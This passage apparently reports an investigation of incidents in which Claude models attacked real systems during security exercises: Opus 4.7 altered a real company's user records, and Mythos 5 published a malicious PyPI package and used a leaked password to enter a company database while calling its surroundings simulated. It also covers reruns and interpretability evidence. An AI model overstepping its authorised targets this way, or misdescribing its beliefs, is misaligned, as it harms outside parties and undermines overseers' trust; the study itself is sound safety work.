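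Claude Opus 4.7 could reach its target but found no flag there. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and downloaded and altered the company's user records. It wrote that the site was real, and seems to have assumed that the company was taking part. In reruns, its behavior depended on whether the target seemed to be permitted, not on whether it was simulated. The model acted against the site about two-thirds of the time, with or without evidence that the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

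Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to interpret. During an exercise, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, because a document indicated that a fictional user would install a package of that name. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. While doing this, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

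If the model was aiming only at simulated systems, it hit real ones by mistake, as a cat pounces on a toy it takes for a mouse. Anthropic described all three incidents roughly this way in July, but in September it withdrew the explanation as too strong because it had relied on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about only around 1 percent of it.

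The reruns of Mythos 5 point to different goals. Stronger hints that the internet was real, added just before the model settled on its plan, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged the possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. This suggests that its goal was to take the flag by any route, real or not. When a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never used that route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This suggests instead that its goal excluded attacking real systems. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns had followed. The setting of a working thermostat does not fade in this way.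 If something inside Mythos 5 played the same role as that setting, either it changed during the run or something else often overrode it.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools' output described the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because their output can be false. The reruns also have limits, since they start partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and in the longer ones another Claude model invented the outside systems' replies.

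Anthropic then built a simulated exercise whose flag lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the systems, or the people it was dealing with, as fake. This time it was right, so the exercise cannot show what the same model would do if it believed both were real. Anthropic examined the fourth incident only briefly. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate all four incidents but had not yet reported when the assessment appeared.
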